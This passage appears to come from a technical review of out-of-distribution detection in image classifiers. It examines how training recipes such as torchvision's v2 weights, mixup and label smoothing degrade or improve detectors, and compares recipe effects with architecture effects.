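GEN and MSP use only the network's outputs and still work on v2. GEN has the highest AUROC of the eight detectors on v2, 2.5 points above KNN. A user of v2 weights can avoid most of the damage by scoring the outputs with a different formula, without access to the features.

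### The ranking over 56 networks

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked the 21 detectors on each of their networks and averaged the ranks. A detector that always came first would have a mean rank of 1, and one with random ranks would average 11. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM, which they name as second along with NNGuide, had a mean rank of 6.54 and a narrower interval of 5.84 to 7.24. MSP was among the detectors with poor mean ranks.

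The widths of the intervals imply that SCALE's rank has a standard deviation of about 4 places across networks, compared with about 2.6 for GRAM. SCALE is therefore often near the top but sometimes mediocre. Krumpl and colleagues call detectors like SCALE and ReAct specialists, and GRAM and fDBD generalists. On average, GRAM's AUROC is only 1.74 points lower on the other networks than on the baseline, and fDBD's is 2.17 points lower.

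The formulas again suggest why. SCALE multiplies an image's features by

exp(sum of all activations / sum of the largest activations)

and then typically computes an energy score. Suppose that an ID image and an OOD image both have ten activations that add up to 10. The two largest add up to 4 for the ID image and 5 for the OOD image, so SCALE multiplies the ID features by e^2.5, or 12.2, and the OOD features by e^2, or 7.4. This increases the difference between their scores. Now suppose that a new recipe makes the features so sparse that the two largest activations account for nearly the whole sum in both images. Both factors are then about e, or 2.7, and SCALE no longer helps. The v2 recipe does make features much sparser, though not necessarily to this extreme.

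ReAct clips activations above a threshold, because OOD images tend to produce a few unusually high activations in ordinary networks. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, ReAct's FPR@95 is 16.75% on the baseline, 40.46% with mixup, 58.51% with CutMix and 88.55% with v2. ReAct has a lower FPR@95 than the largest logit on the first three networks, but a higher one on v2, where the largest logit's FPR@95 is 77.52%.

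fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector) estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, then divides by their distance from the average of the training features. If a recipe shrinks all features around that average by half, both distances halve and the score stays the same. GRAM records the typical range of correlations between activations in many layers of each network, so its reference values adapt to the recipe. The early layers may also help it with simple images such as handwritten digits, where the choice of recipe often has a particularly large effect on other detectors.

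### Whether detectors are specialized to one recipe

Krumpl and colleagues argue that many detectors work best on the baseline because researchers developed and tested them on networks like it. ASH, SCALE, ReAct, DICE and GradNorm get their best or nearly best results on the baseline.

The problem is more likely to lie in the scoring rules than in outdated settings, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each network. For SCALE, they tried seven values of the percentile that determines which activations count as the largest.

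SCALE can have the best average over the 56 networks and still be a poor choice for v2, because many of those networks resemble the baseline in how well they support detection. Half of them, counting the baseline itself, have a mean AUROC within two points of the baseline's, and only ten use the modern recipes from torchvision and timm. Separate rankings for each group of recipes would show whether SCALE is a poor choice for v2.

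Retuning may also have raised SCALE's rank. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors on a validation set that included OOD images. SCALE, ASH and ReAct could benefit from this, whereas GRAM, NNGuide and the energy score had no settings to tune. An engineer without OOD images for tuning might get a different ranking.

The results show that some detectors depend on properties of the baseline's logits or features. They are weaker evidence that this dependence comes from how researchers developed the detectors. The energy score is a simple formula with no tuned settings in this comparison, yet it loses almost as much as ASH on v2. The baseline is also the third-best network of the 56 by mean AUROC, so many detectors would do well on it even if they had been developed on other networks. To test whether development history matters, researchers could develop a new detector on v2 networks alone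 and see whether it loses accuracy on v1.

### Predicting which detector suits a network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the geometry of a network's features predicts which detectors will work on it. They compared 22 detectors on small image datasets, using VGG-13, vision transformers and three ways of training:

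- ordinary cross-entropy, with an extra module that estimates confidence
- a method that gives the network hints of the correct label when its confidence is low
- a loss that lets the network abstain at a cost

The broad pattern on VGG-13 was the same for all three. The energy score and MLS did well on OOD images close to the training classes. As the images became less similar to those classes, fDBD and CTM, which compares the direction of an image's features with a class average, became more competitive. The best detector still differed among the three, and training with the option to abstain made Mahalanobis distance more competitive on the most distant images.

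This suggests that changing the training method doesn't always reorder the detectors as drastically as v2 does. But none of the three methods uses mixup or label smoothing, so the study doesn't test the ingredients most likely to cause the reversals in Xiong and colleagues' results.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then measured in eight ways how close each network's features were to neural collapse. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. The association remained after they controlled for performance on ID images, which fits Krumpl and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor guide. This is still a correlation, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that training networks with controlled degrees of collapse would be a better test of cause.

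They also used the eight measures to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network, without any OOD images. After fitting the predictor to VGG-13 networks, they applied it to 47 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, including 16 ResNet-50s with different recipes. The shortlists had about eight of 21 detectors on average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured regret, which is how much worse the best detector on the shortlist is than the best of all 21:

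| Test images for the 16 ResNet-50s | Regret, predicted shortlist | Regret, random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Far-OOD | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| All | 0.83 | 1.42 |

The predictions beat random shortlists most clearly on near-OOD images. The far-OOD difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treat the results for each family of networks as exploratory. Across all 47 classifiers, the average regret was 1.05 with the predictor and 1.25 with a random shortlist, so most of the predictor's advantage over any single detector came from having about eight detectors to choose from. Regret is also measured only for the best detector on the list, and an engineer would still need suitable OOD images to find out which one that is.

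## Retraining the last layer and revising the recipe

Retraining only the last layer can repair a network's out-of-distribution detection and help show what damaged it. If MLS recovers, the features must still hold the information that MLS needs, and the old last layer was using it badly. If MLS stays poor, the fault is probably in the features. Xiong and colleagues ran this experiment on torchvision's v2 networks.

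### AugDelete

Their method, AugDelete (augmentation deletion), keeps the feature extractor G and retrains W and b:

1. Pass each training image through G once, without mixup or any other augmentation, and store its feature vector.
2. Give each stored vector a one-hot label.
3. Starting from the old W and b, train the last layer on these vectors with ordinary cross-entropy. Xiong and colleagues do this for 15 epochs.

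The method is cheap because the large part of the network processes each image only once. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Detector | v1 | v2 | v2 after AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | 83.08 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | 81.83 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | 83.10 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | 77.54 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | 79.91 |

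MLS recovers everything it lost, and accuracy falls only from 80.92% to 80.31%, still four points above v1. KNN doesn't change, as expected. Xiong and colleagues found a significant improvement with only a tenth of the training images, and the gain levelled off once they used 20% to 30% of them.

Retraining must change the directions or relative lengths of W's rows, because simply scaling the logits back up would leave the order of the MLS scores unchanged. The energy score does depend on the size of the logits. It was 20 points behind MLS before retraining and about 1 point behind afterwards, which is expected if wider gaps between logits reduce the contribution of the 999 wrong classes.

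#### What retraining leaves unrepaired

NNGuide recovers only about half of its loss. It outperforms both the energy score and KNN with v1, but is worse than both after AugDelete. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to damaged features. Since KNN loses less than a point between v1 and v2, the damage must affect NNGuide's cosine-weighted average much more than the distance to the nearest neighbours.

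MLS also recovers less fully than its mean AUROC suggests. Compared with v1, the repaired network is 2.2 points better on near-OOD images and 2.1 points worse on far-OOD ones. Its FPR@95 is 63.11%, against 53.02% for v1, so v1 would still be the better detector for an engineer who needs a strict threshold.

Xiong and colleagues also applied AugDelete to the ResNet-18 networks from their ImageNet-200 ablation. The last column compares the gain from AugDelete with the original loss relative to v1.

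| Training recipe | MLS before | MLS after | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 87.01 | 86.72 | |
| v1 with label smoothing | 84.00 | 84.86 | 29% |
| v1 with mixup and CutMix | 85.09 | 85.80 | 37% |
| v1 with all three | 83.30 | 84.96 | 45% |
| v1 with all three, random erasing and TrivialAugment | 82.84 | 85.82 | 71% |
| Full v2, 200 epochs | 81.96 | 86.35 | 87% |

The first row is a control. Retraining the last layer of a v1 network doesn't improve it, so the gains in the other rows come from correcting something in those recipes rather than from the extra training.

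With label smoothing alone, KNN's mean AUROC is only 0.3 points lower than with v1, so distances between features still separate ID from OOD images well. Yet retraining the last layer recovers less than a third of the AUROC that MLS lost. Smoothing may have changed the features in a way that hurts a linear layer more than it hurts KNN, or 15 epochs may be too few to remove the influence of the old W and b. Retraining for longer, from random starting weights, would help decide between these explanations.

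On CIFAR-10, AugDelete fully repairs the damage from soft labels. It raises the mean AUROC from 84.09 to 91.23 for label smoothing and from 86.64 to 91.09 for mixup with CutMix (after correcting the swapped rows mentioned earlier). Both are higher than v1's AUROC, which is 89.31 before the same retraining and 89.71 after it. How much of the damage a new last layer can repair therefore depends on the dataset as well as the recipe.

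#### Other architectures

The ImageNet results for other convolutional networks are mixed:

| Architecture | MLS, v1 | MLS, v2 | MLS, v2 after AugDelete | Accuracy, v2 (%) | Accuracy after AugDelete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 83.93 | 75.67 | 84.46 | 81.22 | 80.92 |
| RegNet | 83.36 | 75.27 | 82.27 | 82.96 | 82.86 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 83.86 | 67.44 | 80.26 | 81.64 | 81.45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.35 | 77.32 | 79.54 | 72.22 | 70.24 |

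Wide ResNet-50 gains almost 13 points but remains 3.6 points below v1. For MobileNetV2, the repair makes little sense, because v1 is a better detector and has higher accuracy (71.91%). Two transformers also improve, Swin-T from 80.23 to 85.99 and ViT-B/16 from 75.92 to 85.85, although neither has a v1 version for comparison.

Compared with AugDelete, which retrains only the last layer, retraining the whole network on plain images raises ResNet-50's AUROC by a further 0.6 points but lowers Swin-T's by 3.5. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training without augmentation damages the pretrained features, which would also explain why both networks lose some accuracy.

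### The timm A1 network

The timm A1 network has the same label smoothing and mixing settings as v2 but almost matches v1's MLS AUROC before any repair, so those settings don't always cause a collapse like v2's. AugDelete then raises A1 well above v1:

| Detector | A1 | A1 after AugDelete | v2 after AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 82.43 | 88.14 | 83.08 |
| Energy | 81.81 | 89.60 | 81.83 |
| GEN | 84.07 | 89.55 | 83.10 |
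| ViM | 81.66 | 88.93 | 83.10 |
| NNGuide | 82.95 | 86.11 | 77.54 |

The networks in the last two columns have the same architecture and method of retraining the last layer, so the 5-point difference in MLS must come mostly from the features. A recipe with soft labels can apparently produce features that support detection better than v1's do, even if the last layer trained with that recipe doesn't take advantage of them.

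One possible reason is A1's binary cross-entropy, which treats both classes in a blend as fully present. Training then does less to lower the cat logit when an image shows signs of mixing.

But A1 and v2 differ in other ways too. Any explanation of why A1 detects well also has to account for its variant A1h, which did nearly as badly as v2 in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues.

AugDelete trains A1's new last layer with softmax cross-entropy, which changes the loss as well as the labels. Either change could explain the 5.7-point gain in MLS. A direct test would be to train one network with the v2 recipe and binary cross-entropy, and another with the A1 recipe and softmax cross-entropy. Xiong and colleagues describe their timm results as preliminary.

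### RegMixup

AugDelete leaves the features as they are, so improving them requires a different training recipe. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, kept mixup but added an ordinary loss on clean images:

L = H(y, p(x)) + η H(y_mix, p(x_mix))

H is cross-entropy, p(x) is the network's output for a clean image, and p(x_mix) is its output for a blended image. Pinto and colleagues found that changing the weight η made little difference and set it to 1. With the extra loss, training takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup.

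They attribute mixup's poor detection to training the network on almost no clean images with one-hot labels. The network learns to spread its probability over several classes for every image, so its outputs have high entropy for both ID and OOD images. Entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, measures how evenly the probability is spread.

Pinto and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, and made 20 blends of each pair, in steps from one image to the other. With ordinary training, the entropy of the networks' predictions was low for all blends. Mixup raised it for almost all of them, including those made up almost entirely of one image. With RegMixup, entropy was low for these nearly clean images and high for the blends in between.

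RegMixup also works best with much stronger mixing than mixup does. When Pinto and colleagues tuned α for accuracy alone, they chose 0.1 to 0.3 for mixup and 10 to 20 for RegMixup. At α = 20, about 95% of blends contain between 35% and 65% of each image, so hardly any resemble a clean photograph. The network can therefore be confident about clean images and uncertain about blends without confusing the two. With mixup alone, raising α from 0.1 to 20 lowered ImageNet validation accuracy from 77.10% to 71.51%.

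The AUROCs for the wide ResNets, averaged over five training runs, fit this account:

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 |
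| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 |

Pinto and colleagues chose the detector separately for each training method. For most networks, they used a score that ranks images exactly as the energy score does, but they used entropy for mixup because the other score gave worse results. The energy score's failure on networks with soft labels therefore doesn't explain mixup's low AUROCs.

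The original evidence for RegMixup on ImageNet is much more limited. The only OOD set was ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, and RegMixup raised AUROC there from 55.97 to 57.05. Adding clean images to CutMix training, as RegMixup does for mixup, made detection worse in most cases, so a lack of clean images probably isn't the main reason CutMix harms detection.

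#### Tests by other groups

In the broadest independent test on ImageNet, by Krumpl and colleagues, RegMixup did much better than mixup but not quite as well as the baseline. RegMixup's calibration error was 2.94%, against 20.40% for mixup, which supports the idea that clean images restore the network's confidence.

Xiong and colleagues report results for RegMixup with two detectors. The table shows the change in mean AUROC from v1. Judging by the accuracies, the two columns come from different training runs.

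| Dataset | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | +1.1 | Not reported |

The strength of mixing matters more than any of these differences. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup with MLS scores 86.98 at α = 10, 82.12 at α = 1 and 81.50 at α = 0.2. A drop at lower α fits the explanation by Pinto and colleagues, since weak mixing produces many nearly clean images with softened labels. But the size of the drop is odd, because plain mixup at α = 0.2 scores 86.48 in the ablation, and adding clean images should not lower the score by 5 points. Part of the reason may be that "mixup" in this paper often includes CutMix, but even CutMix alone scores 83.93 at α = 0.2.

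### AugRevise

Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise, a recipe for training from scratch. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and adds a virtual separation loss to RegMixup's two losses. After training, it retrains the last layer with AugDelete.

The separation loss treats blends as stand-ins for OOD images. Xiong and colleagues found that the more evenly a blend mixes two images, the harder its largest logit is to distinguish from an OOD image's. A network that scores clean images above blends should then also score them above OOD images. For a clean image with logits v and a blend with logits v_mix, the loss is

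L_vs = −(1 − P_λ) log(1 − P_v) − P_λ log P_v

P_v = Σ_j exp(v_mix,j) / (Σ_j exp(v_j) + Σ_j exp(v_mix,j))

P_λ = m / (m + 1), where m = max(λ, 1 − λ)

P_v is the blend's share of the combined exponentials, and P_λ is the target for that share. For an even blend, m is 0.5 and P_λ is one third.

Xiong and colleagues state that this loss makes the clean image's largest logit 1/m times the blend's, or twice as large for an even blend. Their formula implies something weaker. It is lowest when the sums of exponentials have that ratio, which means that the two energy scores differ by log(1/m):

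| Larger share in the blend, m | Best lead in energy score for the clean image |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |

A larger lead increases the loss again. For an even blend, the loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the clean image leads by 0.69. It is 1.67 if the clean image leads by 5 and 3.34 if the blend leads by 5. So the loss as printed mainly penalizes blends that score above clean images, and doesn't push the two as far apart as possible. This could be useful, because nothing else in the recipe directly prevents a blend from having the higher energy score.

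#### Results

Xiong and colleagues trained AugRevise networks for 100 epochs, using ResNet-18 for the two smaller datasets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the mean AUROC for v1 followed by AugRevise:

| Dataset | MLS | KNN | NNGuide | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.36 → 83.69 | 81.29 → 83.88 | 80.84 → 84.51 | 77.26 → 82.10 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.00 → 87.88 | 86.54 → 87.00 | 87.83 → 89.31 | 86.37 → 87.67 |
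| ImageNet | 83.02 → 84.77 | 80.64 → 82.56 | 86.68 → 87.17 | 76.18 → 77.70 |

All three detectors improve on all three datasets, and so does accuracy. KNN's gains show that the features improve too. But the gains on ImageNet-200 are modest, and LogitNorm, an earlier training method that normalizes the logits, reaches 87.85 there with MSP, about the same as AugRevise with MLS.

AugRevise changes several ingredients at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the separation loss. A closer comparison adds either RegMixup or AugRevise's version of mixup to the v1 recipe. With MLS, AugRevise's version is better by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on ImageNet-200. It also depends much less on mixing strength. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC rises only from 87.3 to 87.7 between α = 0.2 and α = 10, while RegMixup's rises by more than 5 points. Adding label smoothing back to AugRevise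 lowers performance with MLS by 0.7 points, which is further evidence against using it.

All of these AugRevise results come from the group that proposed the method. RegMixup's gains looked smaller and less consistent once other groups tested it with more detectors and OOD sets, and the same could happen to AugRevise. A useful replication would include detectors and OOD sets that Xiong and colleagues didn't use.

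For someone who already has v2 weights, training from scratch may be unnecessary. Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 v2 with AugRevise for ten epochs:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | AUROC, MLS | FPR@95, MLS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 83.02 | 53.02 | 76.18 |
| v2 | 72.84 | 84.75 | 80.92 |
| v2 after AugDelete | 83.08 | 63.11 | 80.31 |
| v2 fine-tuned with AugRevise | 84.61 | 54.01 | 79.86 |
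| AugRevise from scratch | 84.77 | 49.06 | 77.70 |

Fine-tuning nearly matches the AUROC of training from scratch and is 2.2 points more accurate, but its FPR@95 is 5 points higher. Compared with AugDelete, fine-tuning lowers FPR@95 by 9 points and accuracy by less than half a point, though it requires training the whole network.

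## Testing the claim that recipe matters more than architecture

On a single ResNet-50, replacing torchvision's v1 weights with v2 lowers the AUROC of MLS by 10 points. Effects this large suggest a general claim: when two pretrained classifiers differ as OOD detectors, their training recipes usually explain more of the difference than their architectures do. The argument for this claim has three premises:

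1. With the architecture fixed, changing the recipe changes detection a great deal.
2. With the recipe fixed, changing the architecture changes detection less.
3. Published comparisons of architectures usually vary the recipe as well.

The claim depends on both the premise about changing the recipe with the architecture fixed and the premise about changing the architecture with the recipe fixed. The premise about published comparisons adds no support of its own, but it explains how researchers could attribute differences caused by recipes to architectures.

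### Comparisons that change both at once

Two factors are confounded when they change together, because we then can't tell which one caused a difference in the results. For example, torchvision's v1 ResNet-50 was trained on one-hot labels, while its ViT-B/16 was trained on labels softened by label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. If the ViT is worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the cause could be its architecture, its labels or both.

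In this example, the choice of ResNet-50 weights decides which architecture looks better. The table shows how far each transformer's mean AUROC lies above or below ResNet-50's when Xiong and colleagues use MLS:

| Reference network | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v1 | −7.1 | −2.8 |
| ResNet-50 v2 | +3.1 | +7.4 |

Someone who used v1 weights would conclude that transformers are worse detectors than ResNets, and someone who used v2 weights would conclude the opposite.

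Krumpl and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they checked whether their findings about ResNet-50 extend to transformers. They tested four ViT-B/16 networks, all trained only on ImageNet so that none had seen the OOD classes in training:

- AugReg, from a study of augmentation and regularization
- MAE, which first learns to fill in hidden parts of images
- DeiT, from the family described earlier
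- SAM, whose optimizer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after small changes to them

The transformers had higher accuracy but were no better at detection on average across the same 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets. KNN and GRAM still worked fairly well, whereas detectors that reshape activations got much worse. Krumpl and colleagues see this as support for the view that researchers have implicitly tuned many detectors to convolutional networks.

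The recipe could produce the same pattern, as results for ASH show. ASH reshapes activations, and it does badly on torchvision's transformers. But it does even worse on ResNet-50 v2, and it recovers on all three networks when Xiong and colleagues retrain the last layer with AugDelete:

| Network | ASH, released weights | ASH, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v1 | 83.97 | Not reported |
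| ResNet-50 v2 | 53.53 | 81.70 |
| Swin-T | 69.92 | 83.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.45 | 86.36 |

With the retrained layer, ASH works better on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 v1. Retraining doesn't change the architecture, so a transformer's architecture alone can't explain why ASH did badly on the released weights. Krumpl and colleagues tested only four transformers, trained differently from the ResNets, so their check can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Retraining the same layer in those four would show whether the ViT-B/16 result holds for them too.

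### Five convolutional networks with two recipes

Xiong and colleagues tested both v1 and v2 weights for five convolutional networks, so their results allow a comparison in which architecture and recipe vary separately. These are the AUROCs for MLS:

| Architecture | Near-OOD, v1 | Near-OOD, v2 | Change | Far-OOD, v1 | Far-OOD, v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.46 | 69.20 | −7.26 | 89.58 | 76.47 | −13.11 |
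| ResNeXt-50 | 78.49 | 72.06 | −6.43 | 89.37 | 79.28 | −10.09 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.69 | 66.56 | −12.13 | 89.02 | 68.32 | −20.70 |
| RegNet | 78.58 | 72.13 | −6.45 | 88.13 | 78.41 | −9.72 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.01 | 73.89 | +1.88 | 88.68 | 80.74 | −7.94 |

Both premises hold for the first four architectures. With v1 weights, they are almost equally good detectors, differing by at most 2.2 points on near-OOD images and 1.5 on far-OOD ones. Changing to v2 lowers each one's score by between 6 and 12 points on near-OOD images and between 10 and 21 on far-OOD ones.

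MobileNetV2 is an exception, because the v2 recipe improves its near-OOD detection. Including it also triples the near-OOD range among v1 networks, from 2.2 to 6.7 points. It is the least accurate of the five networks, at about 72% with either recipe. Soft labels limit the largest logit mainly where a network would otherwise be very confident, so they may harm detection less in a weaker network. This explanation is only a guess, and the v2 recipe still lowers MobileNetV2's far-OOD detection by 8 points.

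The recipe also changes which architecture looks best. On near-OOD images, Wide ResNet-50 is the best of the five with v1 weights and the worst with v2, while MobileNetV2 goes from worst to best. A ranking of architectures by how well they detect OOD images may therefore hold only for the recipe used to train them.

Ranges depend heavily on the most extreme network, so the average difference between two networks gives a fairer comparison. The averages below are calculated from the table above and ignore the direction of each difference:

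| Networks compared | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Two architectures, both with v1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Two architectures, both with v2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| One architecture, v1 against v2 | 6.8 | 12.3 |

The recipe makes about twice as much difference as the architecture on near-OOD images. On far-OOD images, the recipe's effect is about twice the architecture's effect among v2 networks and far larger than the architecture's effect among v1 networks.

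These results support the claim, but the test is somewhat uneven because v2 changes about a dozen ingredients of the v1 recipe at once, while ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50 are closely related to ResNet-50. Comparing more varied architectures, or two similar recipes, could give a different answer. The v1 recipes also differ in length and learning rate schedule, so some of the small differences between v1 networks may come from training. Each combination of architecture and recipe has only one set of weights, so the test can't show how much results vary by chance between training runs.

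### Adding ConvNeXt and two transformers

Differences between architectures look much larger when the comparison includes all eight v2 networks that Xiong and colleagues tested. The additional three are Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

| Network | Near-OOD, released | Near-OOD, retrained last layer | Far-OOD, released | Far-OOD, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
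| ConvNeXt | 76.44 | 79.41 | 84.58 | 88.88 |
| Swin-T | 75.66 | 81.01 | 84.80 | 90.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.30 | 79.83 | 83.54 | 91.87 |
| Range over all eight v2 networks | 9.9 | 5.6 | 16.5 | 8.2 |

With the released weights, the eight networks differ by about 10 points on near-OOD images and 16 on far-OOD ones. Those ranges are about as large as the losses from the v2 recipe, so they look like strong evidence against the claim.

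However, torchvision's recipes for Swin and ViT-B/16 soften the labels more than its v2 recipe for ResNet-50 does, so the differences among these networks combine the effects of architecture and recipe.

Retraining the last layers roughly halves both ranges, so much of the apparent difference between architectures comes from the last layers and the labels used to train them. With the released weights, for example, ConvNeXt leads ResNet-50 v2 by 7.2 points on near-OOD images and 8.1 on far-OOD images. After retraining, it leads by 0.7 and 1.4 points. The remaining differences between architectures could come from the architectures themselves, the different recipes that produced the features, or both.

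Evidence from outside ImageNet suggests that architecture affects out-of-distribution detection. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (2024) compares networks on medical images and finds a considerable gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S. ConvNeXt-S also beats ViT-B/16 and Swin-T on more metrics, although all three do well. The paper warns against treating ResNets as representative of all convolutional networks, which is a fair objection to any test that relies on close relatives of ResNet-50. But the gap is evidence about architecture only to the extent that the networks were trained the same way, including any pretraining.

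*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) similarly found that ConvNeXt is sometimes more robust than transformers of the time, even though it lacks self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different patches. The result concerns robustness more broadly, so it doesn't settle which architecture is better at OOD detection, but it suggests that self-attention may not be the reason when a transformer beats an older convolutional network.

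### How the detector changes the answer

Xiong and colleagues give AUROCs for several detectors on ResNet-50, RegNet and MobileNetV2, each with both recipes. The analysis of variance used earlier can divide the differences among these six networks between recipe, architecture and their interaction. The shares below are calculated from the published AUROCs:

| Detector | Recipe (%) | Architecture (%) | Interaction (%) |
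|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.0 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Energy score | 72.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| GEN | 5.6 | 93.8 | 0.6 |

On the same networks and test images, almost all of the variation with MLS comes from the recipe or its interaction with the architecture, while almost all of the variation with GEN comes from the architecture. The v2 recipe lowers GEN's AUROC by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, while the three architectures differ by more than 5 points under either recipe.

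MobileNetV2 accounts for much of that difference, perhaps partly because it is less accurate. But with GEN, architecture still matters more than recipe when MobileNetV2 is excluded. RegNet is 1.8 points better than ResNet-50 under both recipes, about twice the 0.9 points that each network loses with the v2 recipe.

The recipe matters little for KNN as well, at least on ResNet-50. KNN's AUROC falls by 0.3 points on near-OOD images and 1.1 on far-OOD ones when v2 replaces v1. ViT-B/16 scores 3.4 points higher than ResNet-50 v2 on near-OOD images and 1.7 higher on far-OOD ones. These larger differences may reflect the architecture, but ViT-B/16 also has a different recipe. The same analysis of variance isn't possible here because there are no KNN results for the other four convolutional networks.

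The claim therefore has good support among these convolutional networks for logit scores such as MLS and energy, but not as a claim about all detectors.

### Why some vision transformers do much better than others

Pretraining is a third factor. Many vision transformers train on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet. This could count as part of the recipe, but it also changes the training data. Researchers who ignore it when comparing models can mistake the benefit of extra images for a benefit of the architecture.

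Galil and colleagues found that the best detectors among their 525 classifiers were all vision transformers trained with certain methods. These include the method in the original vision transformer paper, AugReg, SAM, and a method for pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Transformers trained with these methods beat every other kind of network, overall and among networks of similar size. Transformers from DeiT, DeiT III, a weakly supervised method and torchvision did not.

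Extra data alone doesn't explain the difference, because some of the less successful methods used a similar amount. Soft labels could be one cause, since both DeiT and torchvision's ViT learn from them. But the methods differ in many other ways, and Galil and colleagues say the ingredient behind the successful transformers has not been identified.

These results support the claim that the recipe matters a great deal when the architecture is fixed. They don't show whether architecture matters less, because they don't include comparable convolutional networks trained with the successful recipes. If a ResNet trained the same way did equally well, the training would explain the results, but otherwise the transformer architecture would explain at least part of them.

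Size, which is part of the architecture, has no consistent effect either. Across all the classifiers, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC at median difficulty was 0.45. It was 0.91 among ViTs and 0.79 among ResNets, but −0.85 among Res2Nets, a variant of ResNet. Some families contain few networks, and their members may differ in training too, so a negative correlation doesn't show that adding parameters makes a network worse.

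Galil and colleagues also compared three ResNet-50s. One used torchvision's recipe, one used semi-supervised training (which adds unlabelled images), and one came from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. CLIP was clearly better than the other two at the easier levels and stayed ahead up to level 6, but was worse than both at the hardest levels. The comparison changed the detector as well as the training, because CLIP's score was the cosine similarity between an image and the closest class name, whereas the other two networks used MSP. Adding a trained linear layer to CLIP, or applying softmax to its scores, made its OOD detection mediocre.

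### Two hundred and ninety-six vision transformers

Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, examined the role of training within a single family in much more detail. They tested 296 networks from two public collections. The first has 222 networks from the AugReg study, either ViT-B/16 or ViT-B/32, which differ in the size of the image patches. Those networks trained from scratch on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k and then went through fine-tuning on ImageNet. They cover nearly every combination of these settings:

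- two strengths of weight decay in pretraining, 0.03 and 0.1
- seven levels of image augmentation
- with or without dropout and stochastic depth
- two learning rates in fine-tuning, 0.01 and 0.03

The other 74 networks all started from one CLIP checkpoint. They were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings for augmentation, mixup, label smoothing, weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs. Some are "soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

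Müller and Hein tested OOD detection on NINCO and its synthetic "unit tests", which imitate noise that might occur in practice. They report false positive rates (FPRs).

#### Weight decay and learning rate

The best results on NINCO came from ImageNet-21k pretraining and Mahalanobis distance, but many of those networks failed on noise. For the 54 ViT-B/16 networks with this pretraining, Müller and Hein list results individually. The table averages them over augmentation and dropout settings, with Mahalanobis distance as the detector:

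| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) | FPR on NINCO (%) | FPR on unit tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 83.3 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 82.7 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 83.1 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 83.1 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

Two ordinary training settings can greatly change how well the detector recognises noise, while accuracy hardly changes. For example, two of the networks both have 84.5% accuracy and similar FPRs on NINCO (31.9% and 33.1%), but on the unit tests one has an FPR of 0% and the other 58.5%.

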